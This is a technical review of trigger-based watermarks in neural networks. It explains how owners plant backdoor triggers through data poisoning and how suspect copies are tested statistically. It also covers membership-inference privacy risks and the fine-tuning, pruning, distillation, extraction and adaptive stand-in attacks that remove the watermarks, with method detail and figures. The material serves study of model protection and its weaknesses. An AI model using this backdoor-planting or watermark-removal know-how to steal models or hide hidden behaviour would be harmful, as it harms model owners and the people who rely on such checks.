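# Trigger-based model watermarks: resistance to adaptive attacks and effects on privacy

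## How a trigger watermark is planted and checked

A trigger watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner of a machine-learning model trains into it, so that a secret set of inputs produces outputs the owner chose in advance. The model works as usual on all other inputs. If the owner later finds a suspiciously similar model, they run the secret inputs through it and count how many of the chosen outputs it returns. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, and still usually test it on them.

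Models need this protection because they are expensive to train and easy to copy. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of ResNet-50, a classifier with over 25 million parameters, which takes up to several weeks to train on ImageNet's 14 million pictures with a graphics processor of the time. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, distinguish theft of the file from model extraction. In the first, someone breaks into a device or bribes an employee to get an identical copy. In the second, a customer sends the model many inputs, records the answers and trains a new model on them. This new model, the surrogate, imitates the original's behaviour without containing any of its weights.

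In both cases the suspect model probably runs on somebody else's online service. A thief has no reason to hand over the model file for inspection, and as Lee and colleagues point out, the owner is unlikely to see it without a lawsuit. The owner can therefore only send queries and read the answers, as any customer can.

### Three places to put a mark

Some watermarks are stored in the model's weights. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey and stress test of eleven schemes, describes an early one by Uchida and co-workers. During training, the owner adds a term to the loss (the number that training reduces). The term adjusts the filters of one layer so that averaging them and multiplying the result by a secret random matrix gives numbers whose signs encode a chosen string of bits. Reading the string takes a few lines of code but requires access to the weights. *T2S* (2026) and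 *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), which propose newer schemes, both give this requirement as the main limit on weight-based marks.

A trigger watermark avoids the problem because it is in the model's behaviour, and a list of predicted labels is enough to test for it.

Dataset watermarks protect training data rather than models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, consider a group that publishes a dataset for academic use only and suspects a company of training a commercial product on it. Before release, the group alters a small share of the examples so that a model trained on the data learns a recognisable behaviour. The technique resembles a trigger watermark, but the data owner has no control over how the suspect trains, and the test shows that the suspect used the data, which does not imply that anyone copied a model.

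A positive result on any of these tests is evidence of a model's origin. It does not confer copyright or settle whether the law protects the model, who holds the right if it does, or whether the suspect had a licence. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. For example, *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) calls the test "copyright verification". Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, describe it more carefully, as evidence that links a suspect copy to its original developer.

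### Planting the trigger set

Lee and colleagues summarize the schemes they study as one procedure. The owner makes a set of key inputs, assigns a label to each, and trains the model on these pairs together with the ordinary data. The schemes differ mostly in how the owner makes the inputs and picks the labels.

The owner can make trigger inputs by stamping a secret pattern, such as a white square in a fixed place, on ordinary pictures from a single class. The owner can also add a fixed mask of random noise to pictures, or use pictures unrelated to the task, such as cars when the model classifies animals. Lukas and colleagues trace all three methods to a single paper by Zhang and co-workers. A fourth option is to use unaltered pictures from the same source as the training data, so that only their labels are wrong. These triggers are much harder to spot from the input alone, which matters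 when a thief screens queries.

The label is usually wrong on purpose. A competent unmarked model shown a stamped picture of a cat will mostly still answer "cat", so a model that answers "truck" every time needs some explanation. In Zhang's schemes every trigger gets the same target label. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, instead gathered 100 abstract images and drew a separate random label for each; one swirl of colour became an "automobile". That looks like a detail but it decides how far the statistics of the later test hold up. (Not every scheme mislabels. One that Lukas and colleagues survey uses adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and trains the model to get them right.)

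During training, Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch of training pictures. CIFAR-10, one of their datasets, has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, so a full pass in batches of 100 takes 500 batches and includes about 1,000 trigger images. Each of the 100 abstract trigger images therefore appears about ten times per pass, while each ordinary picture appears once. Over 60 passes, each trigger appears about 600 times. Adi and colleagues tried both training a fresh network on the mixture from the start and continuing the training of a finished network with the triggers added.

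Finally, the owner keeps the trigger set secret. In Adi and colleagues' design, the owner also deposits a cryptographic commitment to the set, a sealed record that fixes the set's contents before any dispute.

Planting a trigger watermark uses techniques known from attacks on machine learning, as Adi and colleagues acknowledge. Slipping mislabelled examples into training data is data poisoning, and a model that behaves normally until it meets a secret pattern has a backdoor. Adi and colleagues noticed that a model's owner could use backdoors, until then considered a security weakness, to prove ownership, and they formally defined the conditions a backdoor must meet to serve as proof. The idea has since been applied to language models, where the trigger is a string of words or tokens in the prompt and the response is a predefined piece of text. *R-CoT* (2026), a recent scheme of this kind,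 credits Adi and colleagues with the original concept.

*An Information Asymmetry Game* states two conditions for success. The marked model must give the assigned labels on nearly all triggers, and it must make the same predictions as the unmarked model on all but a small fraction of ordinary test inputs. Most experiments compare only the two models' accuracies, which is a weaker test than the second condition. Two classifiers can both be 93% accurate and still disagree on many pictures because they make different mistakes.

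### Why a network can carry the mark

A model cannot infer from 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles that a particular swirl of colour should be labelled "automobile". It can get that label right only by memorising the example, which means fitting an individual training example that it could not have predicted from the rest.

Large neural networks are good at memorising trigger sets because they are over-parameterised, meaning that they have far more adjustable weights than the task needs. They can therefore learn a limited number of wrongly labelled examples without disturbing the general rule they have learned. *DAWN* (2019), a scheme that plants triggers in the answers of a public query service, relies on the same property. Regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, does little to stop a large network from memorising these examples. Accuracy eventually drops as the trigger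 set grows, but 100 images have little effect.

Adi and colleagues measured a watermark accuracy (the share of triggers that receive their assigned label) of 100% in every marked model below.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, no watermark | Test accuracy, marked from scratch | Test accuracy, marked after normal training | Trigger labels matched by the unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% | 7% |
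| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% | 1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | not reported | 0% |

The largest loss is 0.39 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the marked models did slightly better than the unmarked one, most likely because of chance variation between training runs, which suggests that differences this small mean little.

Some designs reduce a model's accuracy more than others. Lee and colleagues rebuilt eleven schemes on five datasets and found that most marked models lost less than four points of accuracy. One scheme, which deliberately ties the triggers to the features of ordinary pictures, reduced accuracy by as much as 6.33 points, on CIFAR-100. Its watermark accuracy there was too low to support a claim even before any attack. It is thus fair to say that the simple schemes cause little loss of accuracy, but this is worth checking for the elaborate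 ones.

The best evidence that trigger watermarks rely on memorisation comes from a model that memorises poorly. Poursiami and colleagues applied Adi's method to hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each class by one long vector and assign an input to the nearest. In the simplest version, the class vector is the sum of all its training examples, so a few unusual examples barely change it. With trigger copies making up 1% of the training data, this version matched between 3.0 and 7.7 of 50 triggers on average, about as many as guessing would. Raising the share helped on some datasets, but on a set of clothing pictures the watermark failed the stricter of two statistical tests even with half as many trigger copies as clean examples. Two other versions correct the vectors after each mistake, which lets them store exceptions. They matched at least 47.7 of the 50 triggers, with a mean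 accuracy loss of at most 0.58 points.

### Checking a suspect

Write $T$ for the trigger set, $n$ for the number of triggers in it, and $F$ for the suspect model. The watermark accuracy is

$$
\text{WA}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[F(x)=y],
$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the model's label for $x$ equals the assigned label $y$ and 0 otherwise. A high value is suspicious, but how high is high enough? The answer depends on how often an innocent model would reach the same score by luck.

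Suppose that an unmarked model with $m$ classes matches each assigned label with probability $1/m$, independently of the others. Then the chance that it matches at least $k$ of the $n$ triggers is

$$
P(M\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-j}.
$$

*DAWN* gives this formula in an equivalent form that counts errors instead of matches, and Szyller and Asokan adopt it from there.

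If a suspect model matches 50 of 100 triggers in a ten-class task, it is more than thirteen standard deviations above what guessing would give, which is 10 matches on average with a standard deviation of 3. The probability of getting at least 50 matches by guessing is about $5.8\times10^{-24}$. Most of that is the probability of exactly 50 matches, roughly $5.2\times10^{-24}$, because each additional match is about nine times less likely.

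So a suspect model can lose half the watermark and still be identified as a copy. With the same 100 triggers, 21 matches are enough to push the probability of a coincidence below one in a thousand, so a thief has to bring the score down almost to chance to escape a test at that level. Whether an attack "broke" a scheme therefore depends on the threshold used. Lee and colleagues found it hard to justify any single threshold and report results for several between 10% and 80% watermark accuracy. A model that scores 60% counts as a successful theft under the 80% threshold, but the binomial test would treat the same score as overwhelming evidence of copying.

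With more classes, a model is less likely to match the trigger labels by chance, so the owner needs fewer matches. Using 50 triggers and a significance level of 0.001, Poursiami and colleagues needed 18 matches with six classes, 14 with ten and 8 with twenty-six. In *DAWN*, with 256 classes and 70 triggers, the owner can tolerate 80% errors and still keep the probability of passing by chance below $2^{-64}$.

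All of this assumes that unmarked models guess uniformly. *DAWN* makes the assumption explicitly "for simplicity", and Adi and colleagues build it into their definitions for inputs that have no true label. Their own unmarked models behaved roughly that way, matching 7, 1 and 0 per cent of labels where uniform guessing predicts 10, 1 and 0.1. But real classifiers favour some labels on unusual inputs. If a model labelled 40% of all noisy pictures "bird", and the owner happened to assign "bird" to every trigger, the chance of 50 or more matches in 100 would rise from $5.8\times10^{-24}$ to about 2.7%. That figure still assumes that the answers are independent. For 100 pictures carrying the same noise mask, the answers will tend to be right or wrong together, so an unmarked model could score very high just because of an unlucky choice of label.

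When the triggers are ordinary pictures with false labels, the formula instead overstates the risk of accusing an innocent party. An unmarked model will usually give the true label, so it matches the false one less often than $1/m$.

Lukas and colleagues repair the test by setting the pass mark empirically for each scheme and dataset. Poursiami and colleagues instead remove the assumption by drawing every label uniformly at random from a secret key. Each label then has a one in $m$ chance of matching the suspect model's answer, whatever that answer is. With ten classes, even a model that labels everything "bird" matches only a tenth of the labels on average. They checked this with 36,000 trials per dataset on models that did not carry the watermark being tested. At a nominal 1% level, false alarms occurred in 0.28% to 0.97% of trials, against 0.29% to 0.94% in theory (the theoretical rates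 are below 1% because matches come in whole numbers). This seems to me the cleanest solution when the owner can choose the labels, and it is also a reason to prefer Adi's random labels to a single target class.

Dataset watermarks often need a single target label, so Li and colleagues use paired queries to control for a model's general bias toward that label. They take ordinary pictures from other classes, query the suspect model with each picture both plain and stamped, and record the probability it assigns to the target label each time. A paired t-test then tests whether the stamp raises that probability by more than a set margin. A general bias toward "bird", for example, affects both probabilities and largely cancels out.

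These repairs don't help if the claimant picks the triggers after seeing the suspect model. As *DAWN* notes, someone with access to both models can search for inputs on which they disagree, write down the suspect's answers and present the list as a watermark. The suspect will then get a perfect score, but the score is meaningless because the formula is valid only for a trigger set fixed without reference to the suspect's answers.

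### Membership inference and differential privacy

The mark depends on memorisation, so planting it might also affect the privacy of the rest of the training data, which may include medical records or private photographs. A model that memorises a record can reveal that the record was in its training data, and an attack that tests for this is called membership inference.

The simplest version of the attack guesses that an example was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because models usually fit their training data better than unseen data. For a classifier, the loss is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so confident correct answers have a loss near zero. Suppose an attacker has two patient scans with known diagnoses, and the model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.98 for the first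 (a loss of 0.02) and 0.45 for the second (a loss of 0.80). With a threshold of 0.2, the attacker labels the first scan a member of the training set and the second a non-member. This method makes mistakes when an unseen scan is easy to classify, or when a training scan was hard and the model never fitted it.

Moving the threshold to identify more members also tends to mislabel more non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it mislabels as members. Plotting the first rate against the second over all thresholds gives a curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

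An average such as AUC can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 5% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet at a threshold that wrongly flags only one non-member in a thousand, it still finds about 5.1% of members, roughly fifty times as many as guessing would. Researchers therefore also look at the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This figure is more relevant for watermarks because any extra leakage could easily affect only a few unusual records and barely change the average.

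Differential privacy approaches the matter from the other side and limits what any attack could achieve. In the form that Szyller and Asokan give, a training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $Q$ of possible resulting models,

$$
\Pr[A(D)\in Q]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in Q]+\delta.
$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one record can hardly change which model training produces, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. For membership inference, let $D$ contain the record being tested, let $D'$ lack it, and let $Q$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So the true-positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$.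 Szyller and Asokan trained with $\varepsilon=3$, for which $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 20. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack on such a model can find more than about 2% of the members, which rules out the imaginary attack above. The standard training method, DP-SGD, provides this guarantee by clipping each example's gradient (its contribution to the weight update) and adding noise. Szyller and Asokan expected the clipping and noise to interfere with watermarks.

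### What the attacker knows

How well a watermark survives depends a good deal on what the thief has to work with. Lee and colleagues define two attackers who are alike in most respects. Both have stolen the model file, so they can inspect the model's structure and run any input through it. They also have half of the test set, which doesn't overlap with the original training data, and they know that the model carries a watermark.

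The non-adaptive attacker knows nothing more than that. The adaptive attacker also knows which scheme the owner used, including how it produces key inputs. If the scheme adds a noise mask to pictures, this attacker knows the mask exists but does not have it, the pictures it was added to, the finished trigger set or the original training data. Knowing the scheme is enough to build imitations of the triggers and aim an attack at them, while the non-adaptive attacker can only disturb the model in general and hope that this damages the watermark.

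Both must also end up with a useful model. Lee and colleagues disregard any attacked model that has lost more than five points of accuracy. Lukas and colleagues give their attackers unlimited computing time but labels for at most a third of the available data, because anyone with plenty of labelled data could train a model honestly. Adi and colleagues limit the attacker's time instead.

The adaptive attacker seems the more realistic of the two to plan for. The schemes are published, often with code, so an owner cannot safely assume that a thief hasn't read them. Adi and colleagues' definition of an unremovable watermark allows the attacker to know the algorithm, but their removal experiments used only fine-tuning, which makes no use of that knowledge.

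## Removing a watermark without knowing how it was made

A thief who knows nothing about the watermark can still try to remove it by fine-tuning the stolen model, pruning it, or training a replacement on its answers. Engineers also use these methods for legitimate reasons, such as updating a model with new data or shrinking it to fit on a phone, so a watermark can weaken without anybody trying to remove it.

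A thief could also get an unmarked model by training one from scratch, so removal counts as a success only if it costs less than that and yields a model of similar quality. Lukas and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 100 hours on a single graphics processor, or $43 at cloud prices, while extracting one from a marked model took 23 hours and about $10. Avoiding the need for labeled data is a stronger motive for theft than saving $33. The original model learned from 1.28 million correctly labeled pictures, and a thief can use a stolen model to label as many new pictures as they like.

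### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a stolen model on clean data, meaning ordinary examples without triggers. The attacker needs the model's weights and some clean data, and can update every layer or only the last one. The new training doesn't reinforce the false labels the model learned for the triggers, so the model should gradually forget them as its weights change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to get worse at an old task when it learns a new one.

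Adi and colleagues nevertheless found that their watermark survived fine-tuning. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *REFIT*, suspected that this result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They planted Adi's watermark in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models and fine-tuned all layers, starting at 0.00001 and doubling the rate every 20 passes through the data. Around 0.001, the rate in Adi's test, almost nothing changed. Changes became noticeable near 0.005, but the watermark accuracy fell far enough to remove the watermark only at still higher rates. Each doubling also hurt ordinary accuracy at first, but ordinary accuracy recovered over the next 20 passes while the watermark accuracy kept falling.

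The attacker can set the learning rate without seeing a trigger. They start with a rate high enough to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs in the first few steps, which means the weights have moved a good distance, and then train until the accuracy returns.

With plenty of labelled data, Chen and colleagues removed watermarks this way without hurting the model. With only 20% of the CIFAR-100 training set, test accuracy could drop by 5%, because the model also forgot ordinary examples that the smaller set didn't contain. They reduced the loss in two ways. One was to add a penalty to the training loss:

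$$
L(\theta)=L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 .
$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ in the stolen model, $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits changes to weights that matter for the ordinary task, while weights that mostly store the watermark can still change. The other remedy was to download unlabelled pictures and have the stolen model label them. These pictures could be quite unlike the original data and share hardly any classes with it.

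### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets some weights, or whole units, to zero. The attacker needs access to the weights, and usually some clean data to find inactive units and repair the damage afterwards. The attacker looks for inactive units because a unit that is inactive on every clean picture may be there only for the triggers.

In practice, pruning has done little against trigger watermarks. In *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, Yang, Dang and Chang (2019) trained classifiers on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic noise images as triggers. They then pruned 40% of the parameters and fine-tuned for 25 passes. The watermark accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect match 100%, stayed between 97% and 100%. Fine-tuning alone, or rounding the weights to fewer digits, did no better.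 *StealthMark* (2026), which presents a scheme for models that outline structures in medical images, reports that the watermark's detection rate fell only from 88.78% to 80.61% when half the weights were pruned.

Distillation was the exception. Engineers invented it to compress models: a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The attacker needs clean data and the teacher's full scores for each class, which in practice usually means having the model file. The student starts from fresh weights. To give it more to learn from, the attacker softens the teacher's scores $z_i$ with a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

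$$
p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .
$$

Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 8 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At $T=1$ the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At $T=5$ they are about 61%, 27% and 12%, so the student also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

Yang and colleagues gave the attacker a fifth of the original training data, which the owner had not used. With 1,000 triggers, the students distilled from the watermarked models had a rescaled watermark accuracy of at most 3.7%. The digit classifier lost no measurable accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 classifier lost between one and three points. A student of an unmarked teacher also lost between one and three points, so the loss comes from distillation itself.

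The 3.7% corresponds to about 133 matches in 1,000, where guessing gives 100. By the binomial test alone, a result this high would occur by chance about once in 2,000 trials. However, a student of the unmarked teacher matched about 118, so more than half of the excess is unrelated to the watermark. An owner with a very large trigger set could perhaps detect such a small remaining signal, but would need good data on unmarked models to be believed.

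Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to where the watermark is stored. Their networks learned the general patterns first and memorised the noise pictures later, in parts of the network that were largely independent of the main task. Pruning and fine-tuning alter the existing network. Distillation trains a new one to copy only the teacher's outputs on clean pictures, which the memorised labels barely affect.

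### Extraction

Model extraction exploits the same weakness but requires only query access. The attacker queries the model with ordinary pictures, not with the triggers, so the surrogate's training data doesn't include the false labels.

In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could remove a watermark without knowing how it was made. Their black-box attacker had unlabelled pictures from the model's domain and saw only the final label for each, without probabilities. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they split the training data in half between owner and attacker. For CIFAR-100, the two sets overlapped because separate halves would have lowered accuracy by 10%. The watermarks were a logo stamped on pictures, a fixed noise mask, and Adi's abstract images.

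They also built a white-box attack for a thief who has the weights. The attacker first trains the stolen model with a strong penalty on large weights in all layers, a standard way to discourage memorisation. This removes the watermark but lowers accuracy, so the attacker then fine-tunes the model on pictures that the marked model has labelled until accuracy recovers.

| Dataset and trigger | Accuracy lost, black-box (points) | Triggers still matched, black-box | Minutes to train the marked model | Minutes, black-box attack | Minutes, white-box attack |
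|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logo | 0.3 | 9.6% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, noise | 0.2 | 8.5% | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| MNIST, abstract | 0.2 | 8.6% | 2.6 | 5 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 3.7 | 8.1% | 166 | 244 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 2.4 | 3.4% | 178 | 208 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, abstract | 3 | 20% | 112 | 158 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100, abstract | 1.2 | 1% | 203 | 177 | 10 |

Random guessing would match 10% of the trigger labels on the first two datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100, so the black-box attack removed the watermark completely in six of the seven cases. The result for the abstract images on CIFAR-10 is less clear. If there were 100 images, as in Adi's original design, 20 matches would be one fewer than an owner needs to rule out guessing at the 0.1% significance level.

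These results contradicted several published claims. Adi and colleagues had called a backdoor hard to remove for anyone who doesn't know the trigger set. Zhang and colleagues had argued that extraction takes about 100 queries per model parameter, or 46 million for the CIFAR-100 network, but Shafieinejad and colleagues needed 50,000.

The white-box attack times are for reaching the accuracy of the black-box surrogate, which on CIFAR-10 was two to four points below the original, though longer fine-tuning improved on it. A more serious problem is that the penalty phase was stopped when the measured watermark accuracy had fallen to about 10%, and a real thief has no triggers to measure it with. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest using a detector that predicts from a network's internal activations whether it carries a watermark. Their detector was right 74% of the time on average, compared with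 50% for random guessing, and they had to train twenty other models to build it.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the black-box attack took longer than training the marked model. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, leave extraction out of their tests because of the resources it needs. They argue that someone with enough suitable data and computing power to extract a model would more likely build their own than risk legal trouble. Chen and colleagues make the same point about attackers with large labelled datasets, where it is hard to dispute, but extraction works with unlabelled pictures. Lukas and colleagues found that the attacker needed about 20,000 of these on CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 on ImageNet. Whether extraction is worthwhile therefore depends on whether pictures or labels are scarcer. Labels are clearly scarcer for photographs of everyday objects, but Qiu and colleagues may well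 be right about medical scans, which are hard to get even without labels.

### Erased or only suppressed

If a fine-tuned model no longer gives the assigned labels, the watermark may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but too weak to decide the answer. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell which. They planted 200 triggers in CIFAR-10 models, using five schemes and two kinds of network, then fine-tuned the models for 50 passes on clean data that the owner had not used, and the watermarks faded. They then trained the models for another 30 passes on the owner's original training data, with no triggers included.

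The watermark often came back. After gentle fine-tuning, at a learning rate of 0.0001, it recovered for noise masks, adversarial examples and unrelated pictures (of house numbers), and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% for noise masks. Recovery was less consistent after fine-tuning at five or ten times that rate. Unrelated pictures recovered best, although their watermark accuracy often swung between high and low values from one pass to the next. Retraining worked least well for text stamped on ordinary pictures, and sometimes weakened that watermark further.

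The original training pictures don't show which label the owner gave to a house number. If training on them brings that label back, the information must still have been in the weights, so in these cases fine-tuning had suppressed the watermark without erasing it. Ngo and colleagues explain this using the loss landscape, in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. The marked model sits at the bottom of a basin where the loss is low for both the training data and the triggers. Gentle fine-tuning moves the model up the side of the basin, and training on the original data brings it back down. A larger change can move it into another basin, and training on the original data then doesn't bring it back.

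Retraining on the original data did not restore the watermark in surrogate models made by extraction. When a surrogate had picked up part of the watermark, retraining sometimes reduced that part. A surrogate starts from its own random weights and settles in a different loss basin from the original model, so it contains no hidden copy of the watermark to recover.

Restoring a watermark requires the original training data and the ability to train the suspect model. The owner has the data but usually not the model. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the owner could fine-tune the suspect model through the service that hosts it, or that an impartial third party could do the retraining. A thief has little reason to offer fine-tuning to strangers, so the second route looks more realistic, probably after a court has ordered access to the model file. The examiner would have to retrain unmarked models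 in the same way for comparison. They would also have to decide in advance when to measure, because the scores fluctuate and an owner who could pick the best of 30 might get a high one by chance.

The finding also casts some doubt on older robustness tests. Ngo and colleagues saw less fading for some trigger types when they mixed original training data into the fine-tuning set. Several early studies, including Adi's, fine-tuned on the owner's original training data, which may have helped preserve their watermarks, in addition to the low learning rate.

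### The large comparison and later tests

By 2021 there were many schemes and attacks, but most authors had tested their own scheme against only a handful of attacks they chose themselves. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against removal methods drawn from 29 they had surveyed. For each pairing they tried several settings for both the scheme and the attack, and let the owner and the attacker each choose their best. An attack succeeded if it brought the watermark accuracy below the scheme's threshold and lowered test accuracy by at most five points. Lee and colleagues' eleven-scheme test, from the same year, concentrates on attackers who know the scheme.

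On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 15% for Adi's abstract images but 49% for noise masks, so an attacker has much less work to do against noise masks.

None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. The successful attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on ImageNet. Ordinary model extraction removed Adi's watermark and all three of Zhang's on both datasets. The white-box attack of Shafieinejad and colleagues was less effective. On both datasets, it removed Adi's watermark but not the one that uses unrelated pictures as triggers. Three of the people who developed that attack also worked on this comparison.

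No single attack removed every watermark on ImageNet, but a combination of transfer learning and label smoothing did so on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Transfer learning is a form of extraction in which the surrogate has already been trained on a different set of images. The attacker trains it further on images labelled by the marked model, then applies label smoothing, which mixes each label with a small share of every other class to discourage overconfident answers. This combination worked against all eleven schemes, so an attacker would not need to know which one the owner had chosen. The attacker does need images from the right domain. When Lukas and colleagues queried the models with unrelated images, almost all watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet they couldn't train a usable surrogate.

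They recommended testing any new scheme against this wider set of attacks. Later papers have followed the advice unevenly. *DeepTracer* (2025) tests four kinds of fine-tuning, pruning at every level from 0% to 100%, and rounding the weights down to a single bit. *ComMark* (2025) includes extraction with different data and a different network design, but its fine-tuning test changes only the last layer, which leaves anything stored in the earlier layers untouched. *StealthMark* fine-tunes for only five passes. *ArmSSL* (2026), a scheme for networks that turn pictures into general-purpose features, remains detectable after all layers are fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001, which the paper calls high. Chen and colleagues found the same rate too low to matter in 2019. Their networks were different, so 0.001 may be high enough here, but a test at ten times the rate would have settled the question.

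*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds a more demanding sequence, in which the thief first extracts a surrogate and then runs a removal attack on it. This matters for newer schemes designed to carry over into surrogates. Xiao and colleagues also tried eight existing removal methods on four kinds of watermark, giving the attacker 5% of the CIFAR-10 data. None of the eight removed every watermark. Only an attack that they had built around the way these watermarks are made did so.

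## Attacks built for a known watermarking scheme

The attack that worked for Xiao and colleagues required only an understanding of how designers make such watermarks, not any leaked secrets. Owners can rarely prevent this kind of attack for long by keeping the scheme secret. Lee and colleagues point out that any insider can leak the algorithm, and an owner who wants to convince a court will have to explain how the test works. A leaked scheme also endangers every model the owner has marked with it, whereas a leaked trigger set endangers only one. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the method and relied only on the secrecy of the key, which for a trigger watermark is the trigger set.

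Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model forget its triggers only as a side effect. An attacker who knows that the triggers carry a noise mask can make their own noisy pictures and train the model to stop giving those pictures a special label. These stand-in triggers don't have to match the owner's, because networks generalise. A model that unlearns its response to enough similar pictures may lose its response to the real triggers too.

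Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that takes in a picture and puts out a modified copy, to make stand-ins that look like the scheme's triggers and set off the hidden behaviour in the stolen model. The attacker doesn't know which label the owner chose, so they repeat the training for every class, which takes 3 to 12 minutes per class. They then give each stand-in a random label other than the one it sets off, and add it to the data for fine-tuning or extraction. For pruning, they remove the parts of the stolen model that react most differently to a picture and its stand-in.

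### Eleven schemes and nine attacks

Lee and colleagues attacked 55 watermarked models, one for each combination of eleven schemes and five datasets. Their attackers had only half the test set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10), so they also used the stolen model to label images from other datasets.

The researchers ran six existing attacks: fine-tuning, extraction, pruning, query filtering, planting a second watermark, and forging triggers that the model already answers as the forger wants. They also ran an adaptive version of the first three, using stand-ins. Fine-tuning, extraction or pruning succeeded if it pushed watermark accuracy below 80% while lowering the model's test accuracy by at most five points. Query filtering succeeded if the attacker could tell triggers from ordinary pictures at least 85% of the time, and it succeeded on 38 of the 55 models.

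Every scheme failed against at least two of the ordinary attacks and at least two of the adaptive ones. The table gives the watermark accuracy for the CIFAR-10 models before and after fine-tuning. The last column shows how many of the nine attacks succeeded against each scheme on its worst dataset of the five.

| Triggers | Before attack | After ordinary fine-tuning | After adaptive fine-tuning | Successful attacks, worst dataset |
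|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped pattern (Zhang) | 100% | 24.5% | 26.9% | 7 |
| Noise mask (Zhang) | 100% | 99.1% | 3.8% | 7 |
| Unrelated pictures (Zhang) | 100% | 99.1% | 17.3% | 5 |
| Owner's mark added to pictures | 99.6% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 8 |
| Abstract images (Adi) | 100% | 60% | 54% | 9 |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 24% | 12% | 7 |
| Abstract images, with extra "passport" layers | 82% | 14% | 17% | 8 |
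| Logo hidden by a neural network | 99.2% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 7 |
| Ordinary pictures with false labels | 100% | 1% | 2% | 6 |
| Random images (DeepSigns) | 100% | 8% | 12% | 8 |
| Triggers tied to ordinary features | 15.5% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 6 |

Both attacks on the passport scheme lowered the model's accuracy by more than five points here, so they don't count as successes. In the other rows, every attack that brought watermark accuracy below 80% stayed within the five-point limit.

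Knowing the scheme helped the attacker substantially against only two watermarks, the noise mask and the unrelated pictures, which were also the only two that had withstood ordinary fine-tuning. It also helped extraction against unrelated pictures on CIFAR-10, where ordinary extraction left a watermark accuracy of 95% and adaptive extraction left 9%. For most other schemes, the extra knowledge added little because the ordinary attack had already damaged the watermark. Across all 55 models, ordinary extraction removed the watermark 16 times and adaptive extraction 18 times, counting a watermark as removed only if its accuracy fell below 10%.

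Lee and colleagues think the noise mask and the unrelated pictures resist ordinary fine-tuning because all their triggers share one target label, which lets the network learn a general rule. They also measured how much they had to alter a trigger to change the model's output. The triggers of these two schemes needed larger changes than those of two of the weakest schemes, so a small change to the model is less likely to affect how it classifies them. The shared label can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang's stamped pattern also has a single label in its original form and weakened quickly.

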